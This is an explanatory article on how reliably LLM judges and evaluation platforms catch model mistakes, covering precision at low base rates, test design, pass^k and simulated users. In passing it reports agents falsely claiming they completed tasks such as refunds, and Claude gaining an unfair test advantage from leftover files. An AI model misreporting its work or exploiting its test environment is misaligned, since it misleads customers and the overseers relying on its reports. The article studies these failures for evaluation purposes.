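# How reliable language models are as evaluators of other models' outputs in real use

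## Why language model mistakes are hard to catch at scale

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies use LLMs in products that answer customers, summarise medical records and draft lesson plans. Some of these products are agents, which also call other software to do things such as change a flight or issue a refund. All of these products make mistakes, and automated evaluation means using a machine to look for them. An evaluator is any automatic procedure that scores an output. It can be ordinary code, such as a script that checks whether an invoice adds up, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output.

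An evaluator looks for failures, which are outputs that break a stated requirement of the task. A chatbot that quotes the wrong refund period has failed, and so has an agent that reports a refund it never issued. People can also find failures by reading outputs, and a person's verdict on an output (a human label) is the usual standard for checking a language model judge. The argument for using judges anyway is that people cannot read enough outputs, or cannot read them well enough.

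### The sales claim

Anand Kannappan and Rebecca Qian, two machine learning researchers who had worked at Meta, founded Patronus AI on that idea and launched it in September 2023 with $3 million in seed funding. In its launch release, the company offered to automate scoring a model's outputs, writing adversarial test cases and benchmarking models against each other (Patronus AI, 2023). It proposed to replace manual work. According to AWS's *How Patronus AI helps enterprises boost their confidence in generative AI*, large companies were paying internal teams and outside consultants to write test cases by hand and grade the answers in spreadsheets.

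In May 2024 Patronus AI raised another $17 million, and its announcement ran in AIwire as *Patronus AI Raises $17M to Detect LLM Mistakes at Scale* (2024). Kannappan acknowledged to VentureBeat that automatic measurement is difficult because there is "such a wide space of behavior", but said Patronus could catch mistakes reliably and at a scale that manual testing "fundamentally cannot" match.

That pitch bundles four assertions:

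- Outputs outnumber the people available to read them.
- Open-ended answers have no single correct string for a program to match.
- Errors are rare and read plausibly, so reviewers miss them.
- Software can do the checking.

There is decent evidence that too few people are available to read model outputs, that there is often no answer key to check them against, and that their errors look plausible. None of this shows that software can do the checking. Text that is too large and subtle for people to check may also be too subtle for a program, and the same features that mislead people may mislead the program. Measurement is needed to find out whether they do.

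The company's headline result from 2024 doesn't quite fit the claim. On FinanceBench, its test of questions about financial filings, GPT-4-Turbo answered 19% of questions correctly when it had an entire filing to read. That was a good reason to test the models of the time, but a weaker reason to test them at scale. When four in five answers are wrong, an analyst can see the problem by reading ten of them, so testing at scale only starts to matter once a product gets most answers right.

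### More answers than readers

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to schools, handles millions of teacher and student messages a month. If a product gives 100,000 answers a day, reading them all at one minute per answer would take about 1,667 hours, or about 208 people reading for eight hours each.

Better models do not necessarily make the problem smaller. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, describes a hypothetical review agency. AI-assisted development triples the number of applications it receives, while better screening halves its error rate. The number of harmful approvals still rises by half, even though each review is more accurate.

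A product's accuracy also doesn't show how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The paper also cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

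### No answer key

When a question has one short answer, ordinary code can grade a model's reply by comparing strings. But when a model has to explain to a customer why an insurer refused a claim, there are thousands of acceptable replies, and most of them share few sentences.

The older workaround was to use metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference answer, a text already known to be good. These metrics cost little to run, but they agree poorly with human ratings. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared several metrics with human ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation where 1 means that the metric and the people ranked the summaries in the same order and 0 means no relation. One version of ROUGE averaged 0.165, while GPT-4, prompted with written criteria and asked for a score, averaged 0.514.

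The other founding paper of that year, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), studied which of two chatbots people would prefer. Human votes were slow and expensive to collect, most of the questions had no reference answer, and a rule-based grader looked hopeless, so the researchers asked GPT-4 to vote. It gave LLM judges credibility by agreeing with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

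Both papers showed that a model approximated human opinion better than the alternatives did on answers of mixed quality. Neither tested whether a judge can find the one bad answer among a hundred decent ones, which is closer to what a company with a live product wants. The MT-Bench work also tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. In at least one case, it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was shown misled it. Giving it a reference solution cut the errors to 3 in 20.

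The lack of an answer key makes many mistakes hard to catch, but it is not the problem in every case. Code can check a database to see whether an agent issued a refund. In other cases, people have not agreed on the requirement itself. For example, a citation to a real paper that names the wrong conference is inaccurate, but it is unclear whether it counts as a hallucination, the usual word for content that a model has invented. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for automatic citation checkers, found that the definition used changes which checker performs best, and conferences have not agreed on a definition.

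### Rare errors in fluent text

Several studies have examined how people check AI output. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the replies contained errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. A summary of the same study by epocrates, a medical reference service, says the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

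Programmers show the same pattern. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many ran generic tests that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. Human review can therefore be very weak evidence that code is correct.

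Specialists with time to read also miss mistakes. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, audited the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Kim and colleagues report that it found 53 with fabricated citations that had passed peer review. That is about 1.1% of the papers and a far smaller share of the references, since a paper usually cites dozens of works.

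*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that fluent wording and the look of proper citation can hide factual errors from human evaluators. Errors are also hard to catch partly because they are rare, and human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. *Flow-by-Flow* concludes from this that checking can take more resources as the output gets more accurate.

Reviewers do sometimes catch these mistakes. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI drafts and found one fabricated detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. One error is weak evidence, and the physicians may have done well because a splint is a concrete thing to check.

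How rare mistakes are depends heavily on the task. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital administration, describes a pilot with 356 AI-drafted clinical notes. Hallucinations appeared in 11.5% of cases, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

Mistakes are harder to catch when an agent claims to have done something it hasn't, because the message can read well. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database has no record of one. Advani studied 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, of which 1,730 failed. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent ended by claiming it had completed the task. The share was only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could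 also act on the system and verify its state. A reviewer can't detect these false claims from the final message alone and has to check the database or the trace, which is the record of the run with its inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls and outputs.

### One day's answers

The rarity of failures affects any checker, human or machine. If 1% of the product's 100,000 daily answers are failures, there are 1,000 failures among them. That 1% is the base rate, the share of all outputs that are failures.

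When 1% of answers are failures, a team that reads 200 random answers a day will find two failures on average, and none on about one day in seven. If a bad update doubles the failure rate to 2%, the expected count rises to four, but on roughly a quarter of days the team will still see two or fewer and have no cause for alarm. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they miss nearly two in three, as the physicians did, they will find fewer than one a day on average at the 1% rate.

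Suppose a judge reads all 100,000 outputs with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the real failures, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it passes 95% of the acceptable outputs.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable answers | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The judge catches 900 of the 1,000 failures. It also flags 4,950 good answers, because 5% of a very large number is still a large number. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are real failures, is 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%. In general:

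precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Accuracy alone doesn't show this problem. This judge gives the right verdict on 95% of answers, but a script that passed every answer without checking it would be right on 99% and catch no mistakes.

The judge is still useful. If the team uses its 200 daily readings on flagged answers instead of random ones, it will find about 31 failures instead of two. Reading every flagged answer would take 12 people, compared with 208 to read all the answers. But the judge cannot safely act alone at this precision, because a product that blocked every flagged answer would block more than five good answers for each bad one.

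Precision also depends on both the judge and how common failures are in the traffic, so it does not carry over from one setting to another. The same judge has a precision of 67% at a base rate of 10%, but less than 2% at a base rate of 0.1%. Benchmarks tend to contain a high proportion of failures, so a judge's precision can be much higher on them than in real use. In Kim and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 91.6% of the hallucinated citations and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the valid ones. More than half of the test entries were hallucinated, so about 87% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of the citations had been hallucinated, the same two rates would have given a precision of about 5%.

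### Handing the checking to software

Rohlfs and colleagues ran 21 LLM judges at the company MagicSchool, each looking for one type of failure, such as a factual error or unearned praise. Over six months, the judges produced 2.5 million verdicts and flagged 140,000 failures. A second LLM judge re-examined every flag and failed to corroborate 94% of them. Because the second judge was also a model, that figure measures disagreement between judges and only indirectly measures error.

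In a test on 2,482 synthetic cases, 21 judges raised 4,002 flags. Only 24 of these held up as real failures when checked by fixed rules and human assessment, a precision of 0.6%. Precision was this low because real failures were so rare. The judges flagged under 8% of what they read, close to the 5% false-alarm rate in the invented example.

The team then made three changes. For most judges, an output now counted as failed only if it failed every one of several runs. The team chose the judge model separately for each type of failure. It also softened many rubrics, the written criteria that a judge applies, so that only clear and material failures would count. Flags fell from 4,002 to 88, of which 43 were real, and precision rose to 49%.

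This is a large improvement, but the two precision figures are not strictly comparable because the team labelled the later flags entirely by hand. The team also tuned the judges on the same cases it used to score them. More important, it measured sensitivity only on 570 synthetic failures designed to be glaring, all of which the judges caught. Nobody has measured what share of ordinary, middling failures the judges miss now that they flag less.

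Keeping a judge running takes work. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate dropped from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to spend time establishing that the answers were no worse and only the judge had changed.

Low sensitivity is harder to notice than low precision, because reviewers see the false flags but not the mistakes a judge misses. Advani tested whether five judge models from 2024 and 2025 could tell agents' false claims of success from true ones, using several prompting methods, including one that supplied the full task specification. The score was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so chance is 0.5. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65. Confident closing language, which also reassures customers, made the judges rate the agent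 as more likely to have finished the task, whether or not it had.

Advani did better with a much simpler program, a classifier trained on word counts from labelled runs, which scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The labels came from patterns in the closing messages, which could inflate the score of a method that counts words. But on a second benchmark, where the labels did not depend on the agent's prose, a similar classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge scored 0.54. Software could therefore do this check after learning from known failures in the same kind of task, but a general-purpose judge with a sensible prompt was not enough.

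*When Errors Become Narratives (2026)* describes a similar experience from inside one production agent system. The system's 4,286 tests kept passing through most of the silent failures in the paper, partly because the paper set out to collect failures the tests had missed. Still, the most productive way to find failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would. The developers also added an LLM observer to criticise the previous day's output each day. It found real problems, including a fabrication, but it had its own bugs, one of which led it to report that an output was truncated when it was not.

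A language model used as a judge can also fail, so somebody has to check it. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that if a person must answer for the result, delegating verification to an AI creates a new result to verify, and the chain ends at a human reviewer with limited time. This seems right, but delegation can still help, because checking a judge on a few hundred labelled outputs is far less work than reading 100,000 answers a day. A shortage of human readers may justify using a judge, but it doesn't justify skipping that check.

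### From test sets to simulated workplaces

Patronus AI has moved away from its 2024 pitch. On its page about that funding round, *Announcing Our $17M Series A*, the company now describes research into model failures and leaves out the line about detecting mistakes at scale. In December 2025 it launched Generative Simulators, which keep producing new tasks and rules for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI’s debuts Generative Simulators* (2025).

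In June 2026 Patronus AI raised another $50 million, for a total of $70 million, to build simulated environments, which are working replicas of websites and company software where developers train and test agents. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series B* describes an industry "moving away from static evaluation datasets toward dynamic environments". Glenn Solomon and Dan Cahana of Notable Capital, which invested in the company and so has an interest in the story, give a similar account in *The Infrastructure Layer That Defines What Frontier AI Can Do* (2026). They write that Patronus found it could have more impact by helping to improve the models themselves.

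"Manual review does not scale", Kannappan says again in the funding release, which ran as Venture Capital Access Online's *Patronus AI Raises $50 Million Series B* (2026). But the company is now concentrating on finance and software engineering, and SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI grabs $50M in funding to stress-test AI agents* (2026) quotes Kannappan describing its focus as problems "that you can immediately check and verify". In tasks like these, one can check whether the code runs or the numbers add up, which removes much of the need for a judge's opinion. This approach leaves out work that can only be judged by opinion, and Kannappan acknowledges that many more areas are hard or impossible to verify in this way.

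Simulation also has a validity problem, because it may not measure the quality it is supposed to measure. A replica that lacks the messy cases of real life will pass agents that later break, as The Next Web's *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents* (2026) points out. Customers also keep sending requests that no simulation contained, so the older practice of monitoring live traffic continues. Three months after the Patronus round, Dina (2026), in *Raindrop Series A takes it to $50m for agent monitoring*, reported that Raindrop, a startup that sells software for catching agents as they fail in production, had raised a total of $50 million.

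## How an evaluation platform tests an application

Suppose an online shop's support assistant, built on a language model, tells a customer that they have 60 days to return a purchase for a refund, when the limit is 30. An evaluation platform is software that a team can use to find such mistakes. It records what the assistant does, runs it on test cases, applies evaluators to the results and stores the scores.

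### What the trace records

The customer asks about returning a kettle they bought 45 days ago. The assistant looks up the order, searches the shop's help pages and replies that the return is fine, because refunds run for 60 days. The platform stores all of this as one trace. On LangSmith, an evaluation platform from the company LangChain, it might hold the following:

| Part of the trace | Contents |
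|---|---|
| Input | A question about returning a kettle |
| Instructions | The shop's standing prompt for the assistant |
| Order lookup | The order number sent, and the purchase date that came back |
| Help-page search | The search terms, and the passage that came back |
| Output | A reply offering a refund, with a 60-day limit |
| Metadata | Time, model version, cost, any feedback from the customer |

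The help-page search matters most here because the wrong reply could have several causes. If the search returned a passage that gives 30 days, the model misreported its source. If it returned an old page from a holiday season when the shop allowed 60 days, the model copied its source correctly and someone needs to remove the page. If it returned nothing, the model guessed. A team that keeps only the final reply can't tell which of these happened. OpenAI's *Trace grading* recommends scoring the whole log because testing only the result gives less information about why an agent failed.

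### A test case that exposes the mistake

A test case is an input with a criterion for success. In LangSmith it can also include a reference output, which goes to the evaluators but not to the application.

A test can reveal an error only if its inputs trigger that error. Whether the refund limit is 30 or 60 days, a customer who bought a kettle 10 days ago is due a refund and one who bought it 90 days ago is not, so an assistant using the wrong limit would get both decisions right. The two limits give different results only for purchases between 31 and 60 days old, so a hundred refund questions could miss the error if none involved a purchase in that range. Asking the assistant directly how long the refund period is would also expose the error.

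Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, discuss a similar case in their guide *AI Evals*. A shopping bot gives the wrong return policy on the fourth turn of a conversation. They suggest first asking the bot for the return window in a single message. If it still gets it wrong, the earlier conversation wasn't the cause. If the failure depends on the conversation, the team can replay the real messages up to the wrong answer and test only the next reply.

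The test set also needs customers who are owed a refund. Otherwise, a team could pass the tests by making the assistant refuse everyone. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, describes the same problem with web search in Claude. Testing only whether the model searched when it should could produce a model that searched for almost everything.

Anthropic's engineers say two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good test case. The kettle case would fail that standard if the shop counted its 30 days from delivery and the test gave only the purchase date.

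### Why the evaluator needs the policy

Two shops' assistants might both tell customers that they have 60 days to return an item, when one shop allows 60 days and the other allows only 30. An LLM judge that receives only the question and the reply gets the same text from both shops, so it can't tell which reply is wrong. A more capable judge couldn't either, because the shop's return policy isn't in its input.

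The team can supply that fact by giving the judge either a reference answer, the policy itself, or the passage that the assistant retrieved. The retrieved passage is the weakest option. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent asks a judge whether the response is "grounded in fetch_policy tool results", meaning whether the retrieved policy supports it. If the assistant retrieved the old 60-day page, its reply would pass that check and still be wrong. To catch the error, the judge needs a copy of the policy that didn't come from the assistant's search.

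Live conversations are harder to check because nobody has written reference answers for them. LangChain therefore checks correctness against reference answers only on prepared test sets. A refund limit is easier to check than most facts, since it is the same for every customer and the team can put it in the judge's prompt. The team then has to update the prompt whenever the policy changes, or the judge will flag correct replies.

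Giving every judge the entire trace is not a good solution either. Husain and Shankar warn that irrelevant text can make a judge worse. They recommend removing one piece of context at a time and checking whether the judge still agrees with human labels.

### Where test cases come from

Once the assistant is live, real conversations show what customers ask and how they phrase it. LangChain suggests turning conversations with negative feedback into test cases. This approach would find the kettle mistake late, because a customer told they can have a refund has no reason to complain until the shop refuses it. Real conversations also contain private data, and a feature that hasn't launched has no conversations to use.

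People who know the business can write test cases before launch. LangChain recommends starting with 10 to 20, and Anthropic with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A refunds manager would probably think to test day 30 and day 31, but might not think of a customer who types only "returns". OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* gives that message as an example of a request with too little context.

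A language model can generate many more cases. Husain and Shankar first choose the ways requests can differ, such as the type of problem and the customer's mood, and write 20 combinations by hand. A model then proposes more combinations, and a separate prompt turns each one into a customer's question. They advise against simply asking the model for test questions, because the results tend to be generic and repetitive. If the shop included the age of the purchase, their method would probably produce a 45-day case without anyone having to think of it. But generated cases can't show how common a failure is, and they often miss the quirks of specialised documents and less common dialects.

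For longer conversations, a second language model can play the customer and respond to whatever the assistant says. This tests how the assistant handles follow-up questions and changes of mind, which a fixed list of inputs would leave out. However, simulated customers don't behave much like real ones.

OpenAI recommends mixing sources and warns against test sets that don't reflect real traffic. A set that matched the shop's traffic exactly, though, might contain very few purchases between 31 and 60 days old, so the team should add more. This makes the set better at finding the mistake, but the team can no longer use its pass rate to estimate how often customers encounter it.

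### Code first, a judge for what remains

Most guides recommend running the cheapest and most definite checks first. Anthropic's engineers prefer to grade with code where it works, use language models where needed, and use human graders sparingly. *Agents are users, so your software needs evals*, published in November 2026 by the cloud company Vercel, sorts tests by how many model calls they need and recommends the lowest tier that can catch the problem.

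Code can query the database for a refund and also check that the assistant looked up the right order. Anthropic's sample test checks that the ticket is resolved, that the refund is processed, and that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and finished within ten turns. Checking the final state matters because a log can show success when the result is wrong. In Vercel's example, an agent successfully orders a hot latte for someone who asked for an iced one.

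A database check would miss the kettle mistake, though. The assistant promised a refund but didn't issue one, so the database is correct and only the reply is wrong. *τ-bench*, a widely used test of customer-service agents in simulated shops and airlines, checks both. An agent passes only if the final database matches the expected one and its replies contain the required information, which code finds by searching for set strings (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*).

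String matching suits a task like OpenAI's example, in which a model labels support tickets as hardware, software or other, but it doesn't suit the assistant's replies. A search for "30 days" would fail a correct reply that said "until 14 March" and pass a wrong one that said "most shops allow 30 days, but we allow 60". For the kettle, a judge with the reference answer could decide whether the reply gives the same limit, though it would be simpler to have the assistant return the refund period as a separate number, which code could compare with the policy. A judge could also assess qualities that have no reference answer, such as whether the explanation was clear.

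Code gives the same verdict every time, but the verdict can still be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes comparing databases as a strength of *τ-bench* because it gives unambiguous criteria and removes subjectivity. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in *τ-bench*'s 165 tasks and then rate the agent. They judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the automatic check to be successful, and 33% of the runs that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

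It isn't clear who was right in each case. A customer who wrongly receives a refund may be delighted, so customers' verdicts are poor evidence of whether an agent followed policy. Automatic checks also make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing one flight-booking task in a successor to *τ-bench* because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the same model's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed errors in the test and gave the model a less restrictive setup. One of those errors was a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991….

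Anthropic's engineers also advise against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designer didn't expect. They still require certain steps in the refund example. That seems reasonable for a step like checking identity, since skipping it is itself a failure.

### Reading traces before building evaluators

A team has to know which failures to look for before it builds any of these checks. Husain and Shankar call the process of identifying these failures "error analysis" and consider it the most important part of evaluation.

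Someone who knows the product reads traces and writes a free-form note about anything that went wrong. In a long trace they concentrate on the first failure, because later ones often result from it. They then group similar notes into named types of failure and count each type. For the shop, notes such as "said 60 days" and "promised free returns on sale items" might both go under "wrong policy". Husain and Shankar recommend reading about 100 traces, or more if new types of failure keep appearing, and reading at least 30 of them before taking suggestions from a language model, so that the suggestions don't influence the reader.

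The shop can fix many of these failures without an evaluator. If it finds that an old help page caused the error, it can delete the page. Husain and Shankar reserve LLM judges for failures that persist after such fixes, because each judge needs 100 to 200 human-labelled examples and ongoing maintenance.

Not everyone agrees that reading should come first. OpenAI recommends "eval-driven development", and Anthropic's engineers often write tests for abilities that an agent doesn't yet have. They argue that this forces a team to define success. Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing tests first, because language models can fail in too many ways to predict and because people change their criteria as they read outputs. They make an exception for known constraints such as the refund limit, which the shop could test from the first day. The shop would find it much harder to predict that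 the process for reaching a human would frustrate customers.

Husain and Shankar also prefer pass/fail verdicts to ratings from 1 to 5. Reviewers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and choose the middle of the scale to avoid hard decisions. A pass/fail verdict is quicker and makes them decide what counts as a failure. These reasons come from experience, and the guide doesn't report a measured comparison. Husain and Shankar also claim that ratings need larger samples to detect a difference. This is doubtful because reducing a scale to two values normally discards information, so the claim holds only if the ratings are very inconsistent.

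A single pass/fail grade can also hide progress. Anthropic's engineers recommend partial credit, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Husain and Shankar would give each step its own pass/fail check, which keeps the detail without making graders choose between a 3 and a 4 on a rating scale.

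### Before release, at the gate and in live traffic

Developers run test cases while they work so that they can compare versions. AWS's *Batch evaluation* recommends scoring a set of sessions before and after changing a prompt, tool or model. Anthropic's engineers keep two kinds of test set. One contains tasks that the agent still often fails, so the pass rate should start low. The other, a regression set, contains tasks that the agent already handles, so the pass rate should be near 100%. If that rate drops, the latest change probably broke something.

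A release gate stops a new version from going live unless its test scores meet a threshold. Husain and Shankar suggest separating the failures that should block a release from those a team can tolerate. The shop might block any version that misstates the refund limit, but accept one that sounds a little stiff. Husain and Shankar keep these test sets small, often 100 cases or somewhat more, and check outputs with code where possible because the tests run frequently.

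A strict gate, which requires every case to pass, can block a good version most of the time if outputs vary from run to run. An assistant with a 99% chance of passing each of 100 independent cases will pass all of them only about 37% of the time. A team could still get that version through by rerunning the test until it passed. Running each case several times and setting a threshold on the pass rate partly avoids these problems.

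Tests are moving into developers' files. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its product for managing tests on its website. It recommended Promptfoo, an open-source tool that keeps test cases and checks in a configuration file beside the application's code. Promptfoo had already agreed to be acquired by OpenAI. OpenAI warns teams that recreate an LLM judge in Promptfoo to validate it again before relying on it.

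After release, the platform scores live conversations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that continuously samples and scores live traces and offers separate on-demand tests for use before release. The live evaluators usually run after the customer has received the reply, so they can detect the 60-day mistake but not prevent it. Blocking a reply requires a guardrail, which checks the reply before it is sent and so must be fast and raise very few false alarms.

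Before release, a team can run every case it has chosen by hand, but in live traffic it has to decide which conversations to pay to evaluate. LangChain lets a team score a random share, such as 10%, or filter for conversations with negative feedback or a particular tool call. Suppose the shop has 5,000 conversations a day, of which 200 concern refunds, and five of those 200 contain the wrong limit. Scoring a random 10% would require 500 evaluations a day and include one such mistake every two days on average. Filtering for refund conversations would require 200 evaluations a day and include all five mistakes, but it would miss problems in other conversations. Husain and Shankar recommend keeping some random conversations in every batch that people review, to find failures nobody has thought to filter for.

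Small settings can affect what the scores mean. On LangSmith, an evaluator that reaches its weekly spending limit stops until Monday unless someone raises the limit, so an unusually busy week could leave the weekend unmonitored. *Consistent evaluator sampling* (Wochinger, 2026) describes an August change to Langfuse, another platform, that makes two evaluators with the same filters and a 10% sampling rate score the same 10% of traffic. If each drew its own random 10%, only about 1% of the traffic would have both scores, and a difference between the evaluators' scores could come from the samples.

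### One success or eight in a row

Because a model's replies vary, Anthropic's engineers run each test case several times. Two measures summarise the results, and they have confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

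pass^k = p^k

An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, but it will succeed in all eight only about 43% of the time (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43).

Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight solutions, test them and keep one that works. A customer gets one reply and usually can't tell whether it is right. For the shop, pass^8 is the chance that eight customers with the same question all get a correct answer. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where consistency matters.

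To estimate pass^k for one task, *τ-bench* runs it n times, counts c successes and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If nine of ten runs succeed, there are 45 possible groups of eight, and nine of them exclude the failed run. The estimate is therefore 20%, well below the 43% that the formula gives for a true success rate of 90%. If all ten runs had succeeded, the estimate would have been 100%. The estimates are correct on average, but an estimate from ten runs of one task is very noisy, so *τ-bench* averages over many tasks. *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) points out that measuring an agent's success can require many samples.

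The two measures together can also show whether an assistant consistently fails certain tasks or occasionally fails any of them. Suppose one assistant always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, while another succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Both average 90% on a single run, but pass^8 is 90% for the first and 43% for the second. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^k by the single-run success rate. With k at 8, the result would be 1 for the first assistant and about 0.48 for the second.

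The formulas assume that runs are independent. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading files left over from earlier attempts, so they recommend starting each run in a clean environment. Failures in real use are often related too. If the old help page causes the refund mistake, the assistant may repeat it to every customer who asks, and multiplying probabilities would badly understate the chance of eight wrong answers in a row.

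### Simulated customers and their assumptions

A simulated environment for testing a shop's agent combines a replica of the shop's software with a language model that plays the customer. The team can test refunds without risking real orders, and the simulated customer can react to what the agent says, which a fixed list of questions can't do. In *τ-bench*, the simulated customer receives a goal, such as returning an item, and talks to the agent. Code then checks the database for the correct changes. The team can also rehearse rare situations, repeat them after every change and let the agent make mistakes without harming anyone.

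The results then also depend on whether the replica is faithful and whether the expected outcome for each task is correct. *SEATauBench* used retail and airline tasks that other researchers had corrected in 2026, years after the original benchmark appeared. The simulated customer also has to behave like a real one, and there is good evidence that it often doesn't.

Zhou and colleagues compared their human participants with 31 simulators, using the same tasks and the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators gave more information at the start and complained less. When GPT-4o was the simulator, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's messages. A real customer might ask only whether they can return a kettle, and the assistant would have to ask when they bought it. A simulated customer is more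 likely to give the date and order number immediately, so the test skips a step where the assistant could fail.

Simulated customers can make an agent look worse as well as better. Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer, which moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then selected retail tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks it had failed in all five runs, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had passed in three of the five. The size of these gaps is uncertain because there were only three tasks at each level, and the agent would probably have passed some of the tasks it failed five times if it had tried a sixth time.

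The gap between simulated and human results also varied between groups of people. It averaged 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. A shop that relied on simulation could therefore miss failures that mainly affect some of its customers.

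A better prompt may not solve this. Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. Their participants were paid volunteers playing a part, so real customers with their own money at stake could differ from both the participants and the simulator. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank the same way.

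## How a language model judge produces a verdict

An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt in front of it and a short program behind it. The program fills in the prompt, sends it to the model and extracts a verdict from the text that comes back. For the online shop whose assistant promises refunds for 60 days when the policy allows 30, the prompt might read:

> You are checking replies from an online shop's support assistant. Judge only whether the reply gives the wrong refund period.
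>
> Policy: a customer can return an item for a refund within 30 days of purchase.
>
> Customer's message: {message}
>
> Assistant's reply: {reply}
>
> The verdict is FAIL if the reply states or implies any period other than 30 days from purchase. Otherwise it is PASS, including when the reply gives no period. Ignore tone, length and everything else.
>
> First quote the words that decide the case and explain in one sentence. Then write PASS or FAIL in a field called "verdict".

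The opening lines describe the task, the policy serves as the reference answer, and the FAIL and PASS rules are the rubric. The program inserts the message and the reply. Research prompts have much the same structure. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) uses a task introduction, one criterion, evaluation steps, the text to grade and a form for the score.

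Suppose a customer asks to return a kettle they bought 45 days ago, and the assistant replies, "This is fine." The judge might quote that reply, explain that accepting a return after 45 days implies a return period longer than 30 days, and put FAIL in the verdict field. The program stores the FAIL, ideally with the explanation so that a person can check the verdict later.

### How the wording decides borderline replies

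Any sensible wording would fail a reply that promises 60 days. The exact words matter for replies like these:

| Reply | Verdict | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you can still return it" (45 days after purchase) | Fail | "or implies" |
| "You have 30 days from delivery" | Fail | "from purchase" |
| "Here's a link to our returns page" | Pass | "including when the reply gives no period" |
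| "You have about a month" | Unclear | None |

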